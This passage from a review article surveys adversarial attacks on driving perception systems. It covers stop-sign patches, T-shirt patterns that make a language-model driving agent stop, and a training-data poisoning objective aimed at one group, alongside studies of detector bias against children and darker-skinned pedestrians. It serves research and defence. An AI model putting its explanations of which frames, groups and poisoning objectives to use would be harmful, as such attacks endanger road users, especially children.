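where v is the car's speed, a its deceleration and f the number of frames per second. The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far the car travels while the track survives on prediction alone. With the deceleration of 3.4 m/s² that Shen and colleagues used, the distances are as follows.

| Speed | Braking distance | Distance travelled in 2 seconds | Sign must stay hidden from |
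|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 3 m | 9 m | 12 m |
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | 7 m | 13 m | 20 m |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 12 m | 18 m | 30 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 26 m | 27 m | 53 m |

The attack that worked at 10 mph hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but in only about 60% to 70% within 30 metres. This fits the pattern, but the calculation is incomplete because a planner that loses track of the sign halfway through braking may accelerate again.

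### Commercial cars

Commercial cars can keep a sign in memory for much longer than two seconds. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which measured physical attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems, reports that these systems commonly store a detected sign until the car has passed it. Once a sign is stored, a gap in detection has no effect, however long it lasts. To keep the sign off the driver's display, an attack has to succeed at every moment when a detection could cause the system to store the sign.

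If a system remembered a sign after detecting it once, and the approach offered 60 independent chances to detect it, an attack that succeeded on 98% of frames would hide the sign on only 30% of approaches. The same memory could make false signs more dangerous, because a system that accepts a sign that isn't there may remember it until the car has passed the spot.

This protection works only for things that stay in one place. A car cannot safely remember a pedestrian at a fixed position, because pedestrians move. Results for commercial sign recognition are therefore weak evidence of how well the same cars would handle an attack that hides people.

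### Driving agents without a separate tracker

End-to-end systems may have no H or R to protect them. *AD²* (2026) tested such agents in the CARLA driving simulator with camera disturbances like those an attacker might cause with sound or electromagnetic waves. Disturbing only some of the frames significantly degraded the driving.

A smaller disturbance seems to need to last longer to have an effect. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a pattern on pedestrians' T-shirts that was meant to look like a flower to people and a stop sign to a car. The aim was to make the car stop for no reason, not to hide the pedestrians. They removed the stop sign from a junction in CARLA and ran the SimLingo agent, which uses a language model to interpret camera images. A run counted as a success only if the car came to a complete stop while the agent reported a stop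 sign.

One pedestrian wearing the pattern never made the car stop in ten runs, whether standing or walking. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the pattern made the car stop in five of ten runs when they kept pace with it, but never when they stood still.

In the control tests, two walking pedestrians with an ordinary picture of the red flower stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and two in plain clothes stopped it once. With so few runs, the difference between five stops with the adversarial pattern and three with the ordinary picture could easily be chance (p = 0.65 in Fisher's exact test). The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the adversarial pattern works better than the ordinary picture.

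The evidence for movement is much stronger. Across all seven kinds of clothing the pairs wore, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs when they walked and in none of 70 when they stood still. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that walking kept the pattern in view for longer, so that repeated false reports slowed the car before the junction.

*AD²* and *Dynamic Deception* both rely on simulation. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap that Wang and colleagues found as a reason to test on physical hardware, in a setup where the car's decisions change what its camera sees next.

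### The frames before the braking point

For a stop sign, the frames in the critical range form their own group. A car at 35 mph that can detect the sign from 45 metres and needs 20 metres to stop spends 1.6 seconds in this range, or 48 frames at 30 frames a second. The detector could fail on all 48, causing the car to run the sign, while the average robust error over a ten-minute drive stayed below 0.3%. The average can also exaggerate the danger. It did so for the attack with 71.2% success, because most of those successes came at distances where the detector could not detect any sign.

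Which frames matter depends on the car's speed and how hard it brakes. The first redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in only about 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. At 35 mph this weakness made no difference, because the car was already too close to stop. At 25 mph the car could still stop from that distance, and it did so every time until Wang and colleagues changed the attack again. Gentle braking also matters: at 35 mph, a car that brakes at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² must start 36 metres from the sign rather than 20.

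The effect of distance also depends on what the car is reacting to. The patches on stop signs generally worked worst at close range, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they attacked OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to the car ahead. Under the strongest attack, the average error was 34 metres when that car was within 20 metres, and about 8 metres when it was further away. They used recorded video, so the effect on braking is unknown, but the errors were largest in the close-range frames that a following car has to react to.

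The car can fail even when a group's error is well below 100%. The redesigned attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign in 65.6% of frames in the critical range, and at 30 mph the car crossed the stop line in all ten runs.

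## Which pedestrians detectors miss before any attack

Even without an attack, detectors miss some pedestrians about as often as the redesigned attack on YOLOv3 hid the stop sign. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on ordinary street images. On average, the detectors missed 68% of the children at night and 22% of the adults by day.

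### Children and adults

The 8,311 images came from cameras on vehicles and formed four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K, which shows American streets. Four of the detectors find many kinds of object, and the other four specialise in pedestrians. Two annotators independently labelled pedestrians as child or adult and as male or female, and a third person settled disagreements. The annotators labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, because age and gender are hard to judge otherwise. This gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. A pedestrian counted as missed if none of the detector's boxes had an IoU above 50% with the true box.

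| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 6.9% | 28.3% | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 7.9% | 30.8% | 22.9 | 3.9 |
| RetinaNet | 20.9% | 48.9% | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| YOLOX | 26.9% | 53.0% | 26.1 | 2.0 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
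| Average | 26.9% | 46.6% | 19.7 | 1.7 |

Li and colleagues checked each gap with a two-proportion z-test, which estimates how often a gap this large would arise by chance if both groups had the same true miss rate. All eight gaps were significant at the 5% level, as were 30 of the 32 gaps for individual detectors on individual datasets.

The gap between the miss rates for children and adults is a poor guide on its own to which detector is safest for children. CSP has the smallest gap, but it misses half of the children. Faster R-CNN has a much larger gap but misses 28% of the children, and four of the other detectors miss adults more often than that. Faster R-CNN would rank first by worst-group error, but not by gap or ratio.

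Li and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The average miss rates became 43.89% for children and 23.75% for adults, so the age gap hardly changed. The revised paper's "20.14% higher" is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the detectors missed children 85% more often than adults.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), an older study, found the same pattern with different methods and pictures. Brandão took the published results of 33 detection methods on the INRIA dataset of photographs of people in streets and other urban places, and labelled the people himself. Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 most accurate. The average miss rate was about 1.3 times as high for children as for adults, a difference of 4 percentage points. Brandão writes "0.04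 percentage points", but his miss rates are fractions.

Brandão's test set contained 589 people, about 40 of them children. His significance test (p = 0.043) compares miss rates across the 33 methods, which were all tested on the same children. The result is therefore evidence that another method would also do worse on these children, but it is little evidence of how the methods would do on other children. Li and colleagues' z-test treats the pedestrians as the sample, which included 591 children.

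### Children at night

Night, like fog or glare, is a regime, meaning a group defined by operating conditions. The averages from the 2023 version show the effect of overlap between a regime and a group of people.

| Pedestrians | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 21.7% | 41.9% |
| Children | 43.8% | 68.5% |
| Male | 20.2% | 20.2% + 16.4 points = 36.6% |
| Female | 20.0% | 20.0% + 20.1 points = 40.1% |

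The sums in the last two rows show that the detectors missed male and female pedestrians equally often by day, but darkness raised the miss rate by about 16 points for male pedestrians and 20 for female ones. All eight detectors did worse on female pedestrians at night, six of them significantly. Over all images the gap was only 1.1 points and not significant, so testing for gender alone would not have revealed the gap at night.

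By day, the detectors missed children 22 percentage points more often than adults. They also missed adults 20 points more often at night than by day. Adding both differences to the daytime miss rate for adults gives 64%, close to the 68.5% that Li and colleagues measured for children at night.

Whether the age gap itself widens in the dark is less certain. It grew from 22.1 to 26.6 points in the 2023 version, and from 22.45 to 25.48 in the revised one. But only about 71 of the labelled children appear at night, which leaves a margin of error of about ±11 points for a typical detector. When Li and colleagues sorted the images into five levels of brightness, the age gap followed no clear pattern. The figures for rain are weaker still. Every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a sample of only 20 children.

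The overall age gap is smaller than both the day gap and the night gap because only about 12% of the labelled children appear in the more difficult night images, compared with about a quarter of the adults. If the children had the same mix of day and night as the adults, the overall gap in the 2023 version would be about 23 points instead of 19.7.

Children at night make up about 0.35% of all age labels. If the detectors missed all of them instead of two thirds, the overall miss rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

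### Skin tone

The evidence on skin tone is much less consistent. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how easily it burns, to divide pedestrians in BDD100K into a lighter group (types 1 to 3) and a darker group (types 4 to 6). They labelled only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators often disagreed about smaller ones.

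The tests used eight versions of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. When a detection needed an IoU (the overlap between predicted and labeled boxes) of at least 0.75, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it was 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors apparently found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. Part of this difference may come from the labels, since a person's box in BDD100K, the source of the test images, often includes a bag or umbrella and a box in COCO generally does not. A version of Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K had a smaller gap, 6.3 points instead of 9.5.

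Wilson and colleagues checked whether difficult scenes could explain the difference. The gap at the stricter threshold remained when they removed partly hidden people and when they used only daytime images. It reversed at night, but that comparison included only 15 darker-skinned people. The whole test set had just 100 darker-skinned people, and the researchers estimated that the average precision for this group could be wrong by 17 points. Confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people.

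Li and colleagues used the larger set of labels that Wilson's team had collected from BDD100K's training images, which covered 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. The 2023 version of their paper reported average miss rates of 31.05% for lighter-skinned people and 38.58% for darker-skinned people, a gap of 7.52 percentage points. King's College London's press release, *driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, described detection as "just over 7.5% more accurate" for light-skinned pedestrians. News coverage such as The Next Web's *Autonomous vehicles worse at detecting children and dark-skinned pedestrians, study finds* (2023) repeated the finding.

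The revised version reverses the gap, with detectors missing light-skinned pedestrians 0.44 points more often. The earlier average came almost entirely from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 30.7 and 28.0 points. The other six had an average gap of 0.2 points, so a change in the YOLOX and RetinaNet results alone could explain the difference between the versions. The study should no longer be cited for its headline about skin tone. Its age result does not depend on those two detectors.

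The mix of people in an image can also change which skin tone a detector appears to do better on. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) ran the detector DETR on FACET, a set of 32,000 photographs in which annotators recorded each person's apparent skin tone. DETR generally did better on lighter skin, including when the researchers artificially darkened the images. But when they removed every image that showed people of more than one skin tone, DETR did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. A gap in photographs like these is therefore weak evidence about the effect of skin tone itself. The cause of the reversal is unclear, because removing images may also have changed the settings, clothing or crowding in the sample.

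### Separating age from size and distance

Pathiraja and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to change the pedestrian while keeping the rest of the scene the same. Each run had one type of pedestrian and one level of fog. Gender and skin tone made little difference to detection, though the skin-tone comparison used only one pedestrian model for each tone. DETR consistently did worse on small bodies, which represented children.

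The largest difference in recall between body sizes fell from 9.45 points in clear air to 4.95 in the thickest fog. Fog lowered recall for everyone, which left less room for a difference, so the smaller gap isn't an improvement for children.

For pedestrians close to the car, DETR was about equally confident in its correct detections of small and large bodies. However, the researchers judged closeness by the area of the box in the image, and a child's box is smaller than an adult's at the same distance. The comparison therefore matched people by apparent size rather than distance.

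Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size, since both the children and the missed pedestrians in their data tended to have small boxes. Comparing children and adults with boxes of equal height would show whether anything besides size contributes. For safety, though, the relevant comparison is at equal distance, because a child's smaller size is part of the disadvantage on the road. A 1.1-metre child 20 metres away looks about as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 32 metres. If a detector needs a box of at least that height, a car approaching at 50 km/h will detect the adult from 12 metres farther away, which gives it almost 0.9 seconds more to react.

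The 50-pixel minimum probably shrinks the published gap. A child of that height falls below the minimum at about 63% of the distance at which the adult does, so the labelled children were probably closer to the camera on average than the labelled adults.

Posture may also contribute. Brandão suggests that children are harder to detect partly because they run, play and bend down more. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured the effect of posture on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons, without age labels. The eight detectors they tested tended to miss people with straight arms, with legs together, or seen from the side, as people crossing the road often are. Hidden legs hurt detection more than a hidden head or upper body. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, hiding an ankle raised the miss rate by about 31 percentage points for ALFNet and 9 for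 Cascade R-CNN. A parked car hides the legs first and covers more of a child than of an adult, but the tests by Li and colleagues and by Brandão left out heavily hidden people.

### Newer detectors and real cars

Khoshkdahan and colleagues included three variants of YOLOv12, a recent general-purpose detector, but their study cannot show whether the age gap has narrowed. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested the slightly older YOLO11 by perceived gender, ethnicity and skin tone, and concluded that the model did not appear to introduce significant bias. The test used general photographs, including the FACET dataset, rather than driving scenes.

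Its results also show that comparisons by skin tone may leave out the people who are hardest to see. Recall was about 3 points lower for the people with gender labels than for those with skin-tone labels, because around 10% of the dataset had no skin-tone label. If that share applies to people as well as images, YOLO11's recall was about 30 points lower for people without a skin-tone label than for those with one.

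All of these measurements come from research detectors run on single camera images, and none is a miss rate for a production car. Brandão notes that a car's camera captures the same pedestrian many times as the car approaches, and that the car may also have lidar. Both could reduce the number of children it never detects. Repeated views help less, though, if the child's size or a parked car causes the same miss frame after frame.

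### From ordinary misses to misses under attack

A detector's miss rate for a group under attack is at least as high as its ordinary miss rate for that group, provided that the attacker can also leave an image unaltered. If a detector already misses 68% of children at night, the attacker only has to fool it on the other 32%.

An attack can narrow or widen the gap in miss rates between adults and children. Suppose an attack hides half of the adults and half of the children that a detector would otherwise find. Starting from the revised averages, the miss rate would rise from 24% to 62% for adults and from 44% to 72% for children. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 10, even though the detector would miss far more children. An attack that hid everyone would remove the gap, while one that worked better on children could widen it.

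Ordinary miss rates aren't enough to predict which of these will happen, because they count a barely detected child the same as one the detector finds easily. Many detections are marginal. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, ALFNet missed 34% of pedestrians at a confidence threshold of 0.25 and 61% at 0.75, so it detected about 27% of them with a confidence between those thresholds. An attack that lowers confidence moderately could hide many of these people, and the share of such weak detections may differ between children and adults even if their miss rates are equal.

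## Why the same attack harms some groups more than others

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still be much easier to attack on one of them, because that group's inputs can have smaller margins. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point where the model's answer changes. An attacker who can change an image by up to a fixed amount, and who always finds a successful change if one exists, flips every correct answer whose margin is smaller than that amount.

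### Two groups of ten images

Suppose a model gets nine out of ten images right in each of two groups. The invented margins of the nine correct images, measured in levels of pixel brightness, are:

- Group A: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 9, 10, 11
- Group B: 2, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8

| Size of attack | Robust error, group A | Robust error, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 70% | 20% |
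| 9 | 70% | 100% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

An attack of size 4 flips six images in group A and one in group B. An attack of size 9 flips more images in group B, because group A has three images with large margins and group B has none. At size 12 the attack always succeeds, so the gap disappears. A claim that one group is more vulnerable therefore means little unless it gives the size of the attack.

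The gap also depends on where the model's decision boundary lies. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley et al., 2020) gives an example of two boundaries that both classify every point in the same data correctly. An attack of fixed size flips the predictions for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other under the first boundary, but 30% of each subgroup under the second.

### Ten classes before and after adversarial training

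The most detailed measurements come from image classification, where the groups are object classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs divided equally among ten classes. They trained one network on ordinary images and another on attacked images, then attacked both with projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by up to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

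In the table, standard error is the error on unaltered images. The last column is the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes the model misclassify, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Class | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training | Correct images flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% | 73% |
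| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% | 68% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% | 59% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 54% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% | 45% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% | 41% |
| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% | 38% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% | 36% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 37% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% | 30% |

Under attack, the adversarially trained network misclassifies about 55% of images on average, but 83% of cats and 34% of cars. More than half of the gap between cats and cars exists without an attack, since the network misclassifies 35% of unaltered cats and 6% of unaltered cars. The rest comes from differences in margin, which is an image's distance from the decision boundary. The attack flips 73% of the correctly classified cats and 30% of the correctly classified cars.

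A class's error rate on unaltered images doesn't fully predict how easy it is to attack. The network makes more mistakes on unaltered images of dogs than of deer, yet the attack succeeds more often on deer. Xu and colleagues also tested a larger network, in which dogs had the highest error rate of all ten classes on unaltered images (26.2%, compared with 17.4% for deer). Under attack, the error rate was 61.6% for dogs and 75.5% for deer.

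Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training hurts the hard classes most. This is clearly true in percentage points, since the error rate on unattacked images rose by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 for cars, but in relative terms it roughly tripled for both. Adversarial training also protected cats much less. Under attack, the network still recognised 66% of the cars but only 17% of the cats.

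The network with ordinary training had a robust error of 100% in every class, but its margins may still have differed across classes. The attack may have been too strong to reveal a difference, like the attack of size 12 in the invented example.

### An easy class and a hard class

To explain the gap, Xu and colleagues analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly. Two classes are equally common, and each input has d numerical features. In the easy class, every feature has mean −η and standard deviation σ. In the hard class, every feature has mean +η and a larger standard deviation, Kσ. A linear classifier adds up the weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold.

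1. All features are equally informative, so the best classifier gives them equal weight. Only the threshold remains to be chosen.
2. Ordinary training picks the threshold with the lowest average error. The hard class has the higher error at this threshold because its inputs are more spread out.
3. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε shifts all of them towards the other class. For the classifier, this is the same as moving the centres of the classes from ±η to ±(η − ε).
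4. Adversarial training picks the best threshold for these closer centres, which lies nearer to the hard class. The easy class is more tightly packed where the two overlap, so moving the threshold this way saves more errors in the easy class than it adds in the hard one.

The formulas give the following errors for one feature with η = 2, σ = 1, K = 2 and ε = 1.

| Error | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
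|---|---|---|
| Easy class, unaltered | 5% | 1% |
| Hard class, unaltered | 12% | 19% |
| Easy class, attacked | 25% | 11% |
| Hard class, attacked | 25% | 35% |
| Average, attacked | 25% | 23% |

Adversarial training is designed only to reduce the average robust error. It lowers that average by about two points but raises the worst-group robust error from 25% to 35%. The two classes start out almost equally vulnerable only because of the values chosen here, but the threshold moves towards the hard class for any values with K greater than 1 and ε smaller than η.

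In this calculation, accuracy on unaltered inputs rises for the easy class, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment it fell for every class. Xu and colleagues therefore add to the calculation many weak features that differ between the classes by less than the attacker can change. A robust classifier has to ignore these features, so it loses information about both classes. They argue that this raises the error of the hard class more than that of the easy class.

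The analysis shows that a gap can arise even when both classes have the same amount of training data and correct labels. But it defines a "hard" class only as one that is more spread out, so it cannot be used to identify which groups of people would be hard.

### Other datasets and shared features

The pattern extends beyond CIFAR-10. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares classes in six datasets after adversarial training. The largest gap in robustness between classes was 6 percentage points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which the model was more than 95% robust overall. The gap was 40 to 50 points on four other datasets and up to 80 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The ImageNet comparison covered only 12 randomly chosen classes out of 1,000, so the gap across all classes may be wider.

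Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, tested whether the weak classes depend on the model. For each network, they recorded how far each class's accuracy was from the average, then compared these patterns between networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same shape. The similarity was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Most of these comparisons used unaltered images, so they are better evidence of which classes are hard to recognise than of which are easy to attack.

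Since different networks do poorly on the same classes, Benz and colleagues look for the cause in the data. They suggest that a class is weak when another class has similar features. Their networks often confuse cats with dogs, and on the CIFAR-100 image dataset they confuse different kinds of people with each other far more often than with reptiles.

Similarity can explain only part of the gap. The networks mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats, but Xu and colleagues found a robust error 16 points higher for cats than for dogs. Benz and colleagues claim only a partial explanation. When they tried to reduce the gap by penalising confusion between classes during training, the penalty either had little effect or greatly reduced overall accuracy.

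### Recent tests of robust models

More recent work still finds the same weak classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) identifies cats and deer as the most vulnerable classes in CIFAR-10 when it compares its method with standard adversarial training. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports results for the worst class alongside the average. For two datasets with more classes, it reports the worst tenth of classes instead, because the worst class does so badly and each class has only 50 or 100 test images.

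*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 22 robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking. Without attacking the models, it calculated a guaranteed minimum margin for each image from the gap between the model's confidence in the correct class and in the next most likely one, then averaged the margins to score each class. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and cars had the highest in 10.

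Models with higher overall scores also tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. This may be partly arithmetic, since doubling every class's score would also double the gap. The training methods that Shah and colleagues name date from 2017 to 2021. Their results therefore show that the gap persists in models still used as benchmarks, but not whether the newest defences have it.

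### Attacks on models of faces

People in different groups can share the same correct label, unlike objects in different classes. Nanda and colleagues studied networks that predict a person's age group from a photograph. They stress that the task is questionable and that they use it only to show that robustness can differ between groups.

The researchers could not calculate exact margins for these networks, so they estimated them in two ways. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the margin, because it finds an altered image that changes the answer. Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an image, gives a lower limit, but for the averaged model rather than the original. In a simple model with known margins, the attacks correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest for 125 of 151 groups, while smoothing did so for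 101.

On the UTKFace photographs, all the networks were less robust for people labelled Black and people aged 40 to 60, and more robust for people labelled Asian and children up to 15. For some other groups, one network was weak and another strong, so the choice of model matters as well as the data. After one pass through the face data, networks pretrained on ImageNet already showed differences between groups, while a network trained from scratch showed almost none.

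The race result has two weaknesses. First, the overall comparison by race does not adjust for age. The networks were more robust for children, so a group with more children would look more robust. Second, the summary score effectively compares average margins, counting every misclassified image as zero. It therefore mixes ordinary errors with vulnerability to attack, and it does not depend on the size of the attack. In the invented example, group A would score 17% below group B, although group A better resists the attack of size 9.

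Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, attacked a different kind of model, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. They searched for a change to the image, limited in size, that moved the code as far as possible, and measured how much the reconstruction changed. They used photographs of celebrities in four groups: younger men, younger women, older men and older women.

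The attack did the most damage to reconstructions of older women, the smallest group in the data. Adjusting one training parameter reduced the damage for all four groups, but reconstructions of older women remained the least robust. Some attacked faces of older women were reconstructed as younger-looking women because a small change had moved their codes into an area full of codes for younger faces.

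Good performance on unaltered images did not protect a group from the attack. Before the attack, the autoencoder reconstructed some older people's faces more accurately than some younger people's, yet the attack damaged the older people's faces more. The amount of training data does not fully explain the differences between groups either. Older people were rarer in the data than younger people and less robust to the attack, but men were more robust than women despite being rarer.

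The study used only 60 images per group, all from the training data, and the alterations were visible. Its results also depend on how one measures the damage. A separate classifier judged gender from the basic model's reconstructions. Under attack, the classifier was least accurate for older women, at 58%, but its accuracy fell more for younger men (32 points) than for older women (28 points). With 60 images per group, each accuracy could be off by about 12 points.

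*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) lists three proposed causes of gaps in robustness between groups: their features differ, some classes are harder than others, and pre-training introduces biases. It also reports that making a model fairer on unaltered data can reduce its average margin, the distance between an input and the decision boundary. Equalising a detector's miss rates for children and adults could therefore make it easier to attack.

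### Noise and blur are not attacks

Noise, blur and bad weather also cause more errors in some groups than in others, but the group they affect most may not be the one most vulnerable to attack. Benz and colleagues found that cats were the CIFAR-10 class most vulnerable to attack, while dogs were the most vulnerable under most natural corruptions. Frogs looked unusually robust to random noise, but only because the network also labelled many images of other classes as frogs.

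The largest of these studies of people, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), tested only natural corruption. It applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels, to 66,662 photographs from four datasets, and tested three commercial face detectors (from Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three academic ones.

Image corruption affected the oldest people more than middle-aged people in every comparison. It affected people who looked masculine more in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and dataset, and people who looked feminine more in 4. In the one dataset with labels for skin type, all six detectors were less robust for people with darker skin, but this difference disappeared in dim light.

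The gender result is the opposite of the autoencoder study's, which found less robustness for women than for men. The cause of the contradiction is unclear because the two studies differ in the kind of model, the photographs, the measure and whether the alterations were deliberately designed. Dooley and colleagues suggest that hair may have affected their result by changing how large a person's head appears.

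Their score compares each detector's output on a corrupted image with its output on the clean one, so it measures how much the output changed but not how many faces the detector missed. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 faces in one group and 60 of 100 in another, and noise makes it miss a tenth of the faces it had found in each group. It loses the same share in both groups but now misses 19 faces in the first and 46 in the second.

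### Missing evidence on road pedestrians

A limited search of preprints found no study that breaks down the effects of attacks on road pedestrian detectors by skin tone, age or gender. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), the revised version of the study by Li and colleagues, measured how often detectors miss pedestrians without an attack, as did Wilson and colleagues. Pathiraja and colleagues added fog but no attack. Wang and colleagues simulated a T-shirt attack involving pedestrians, but the published results do not compare groups.

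It is therefore unknown whether an attack would widen the gap between children and adults. The CIFAR-10 results are only indirect evidence because they concern margins between classes, such as the point where a network may classify a cat as a dog. For pedestrians, the margin ends where the detector stops reporting a person. The class results do not show whether children or adults are closer to that point. Children may have smaller margins because they take up less of the image, but nobody appears to have measured those margins.

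The evidence on skin tone is weaker still. Nanda and colleagues studied age prediction from photographs of faces, while a road detector has to find a whole body that may be only 50 pixels tall. Dooley and colleagues also studied faces, and they tested natural corruption rather than attacks.

It is unclear whether patch attacks work better against children or adults. A pattern on a child's shirt covers fewer pixels than one on an adult's shirt at the same distance, so the attacker controls less of the image. But if a detector barely detects the child to begin with, a small change may be enough to make it miss her. Testing patches on children and adults at equal distances would show which effect is stronger.

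## Attacks aimed at one group, and limiting the damage from corrupted data

An attacker who can test attacks on different groups can find the group with the smallest margins and concentrate on it. If the attacker can corrupt the training data, they can make a group vulnerable instead of searching for one that already is.

### Three attackers

Suppose a system recognises 10,000 people, 200 of whom belong to a small group. It makes no errors on unaltered images. Its robust error is 60% for the small group and 5% for the other 9,800 people, so its average robust error is 6.1%.

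An attacker who picks people at random and uses the most effective alteration on each can expect a success rate equal to the average robust error. If the attacker targets only the most vulnerable group, the expected success rate is the worst-group robust error.

A poisoning attacker who wants to harm a group G changes the training set S into a corrupted set S′. If A(S′) is the model that training produces from S′, the objective is

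max over S′ of E[ 1(A(S′)(x) ≠ y), given that x is in G ],

with a limit on how much of the data the attacker can change. The attacker usually also wants the error outside G to stay low, so that nobody notices.

In the table, each of the two test-time attackers can alter the images of 100 people. The example assumes that the poisoning attacker's corrupted data make the model fail on 40% of the small group and on nobody else.

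| Attacker | Errors in large group | Errors in small group | Error rate, everyone | Error rate, small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks 100 people at random | 4.9 | 1.2 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Picks 100 people in the small group | 0 | 60 | 0.6% | 30% |
| Corrupts the training data | 0 | 80 | 0.8% | 40% |

An attacker who targets the small group causes 50 times as many errors in it as one who picks people at random. The overall error rate rises by only about half a percentage point, which an operator who monitors only that rate could easily overlook. The model's average robust error is 6.1% in both cases, because it doesn't depend on whom the attacker picks.

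The choice of group matters because the test-time attackers can alter only a limited number of images. If either could alter all 10,000, it would cause errors on 60% of the small group. The poisoning attacker has no such limit, since the poisoned model fails on unaltered images for as long as it stays in use.

### Attacks that need a particular kind of mistake

Some attackers care which wrong answer the model gives. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who wants self-driving cars to slow down suddenly so that the vehicles behind hit them. Making a car read a 120 km/h sign as 100 km/h would be of little use. The attacker needs the car to read it as a sign that requires an immediate stop, or as a limit no more than half the real one.

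Group-based robustness measures resistance to attacks like this, which turn one set of classes into another. The groups are sets of labels, not groups of people. Let S be the classes the attacker starts from, here the speed-limit signs and the signs that end a limit. For each class y in S, let T(y) be the set of wrong answers that serve the attacker's purpose. For a 120 km/h sign, T(y) contains seven classes: limits of 20, 30, 50 and 60 km/h, stop, no entry and no vehicles. For a 20 km/h sign it contains only the last three. In the notation used so far, group-based robustness is

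1 − E[ max over z in U(x) of 1(h(z) is in T(y)), given that y is in S ].

Lin, Lucas and colleagues define this metric for a specified attack, so a measured value is an upper limit on the true value, as with robust accuracy.

The two usual measures, untargeted and targeted robustness, are special cases in which T(y) contains every wrong answer or only one, respectively. Suppose an attacker can make each of two models misread 40 out of 100 speed-limit signs. The attacker can only shift the first model's reading by one step, such as from 120 to 100, but can make the second model read the signs as stop signs. Both models have an untargeted robustness of 60%, but their group-based robustness is 100% and 60%, respectively.

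Untargeted robustness cannot be higher than group-based robustness on the same images, because an untargeted attacker has more ways to succeed. But testers normally average untargeted robustness over all classes. If the speed-limit signs are easier to attack than the other classes, this average can make the model look safer against a group-based attack than it is.

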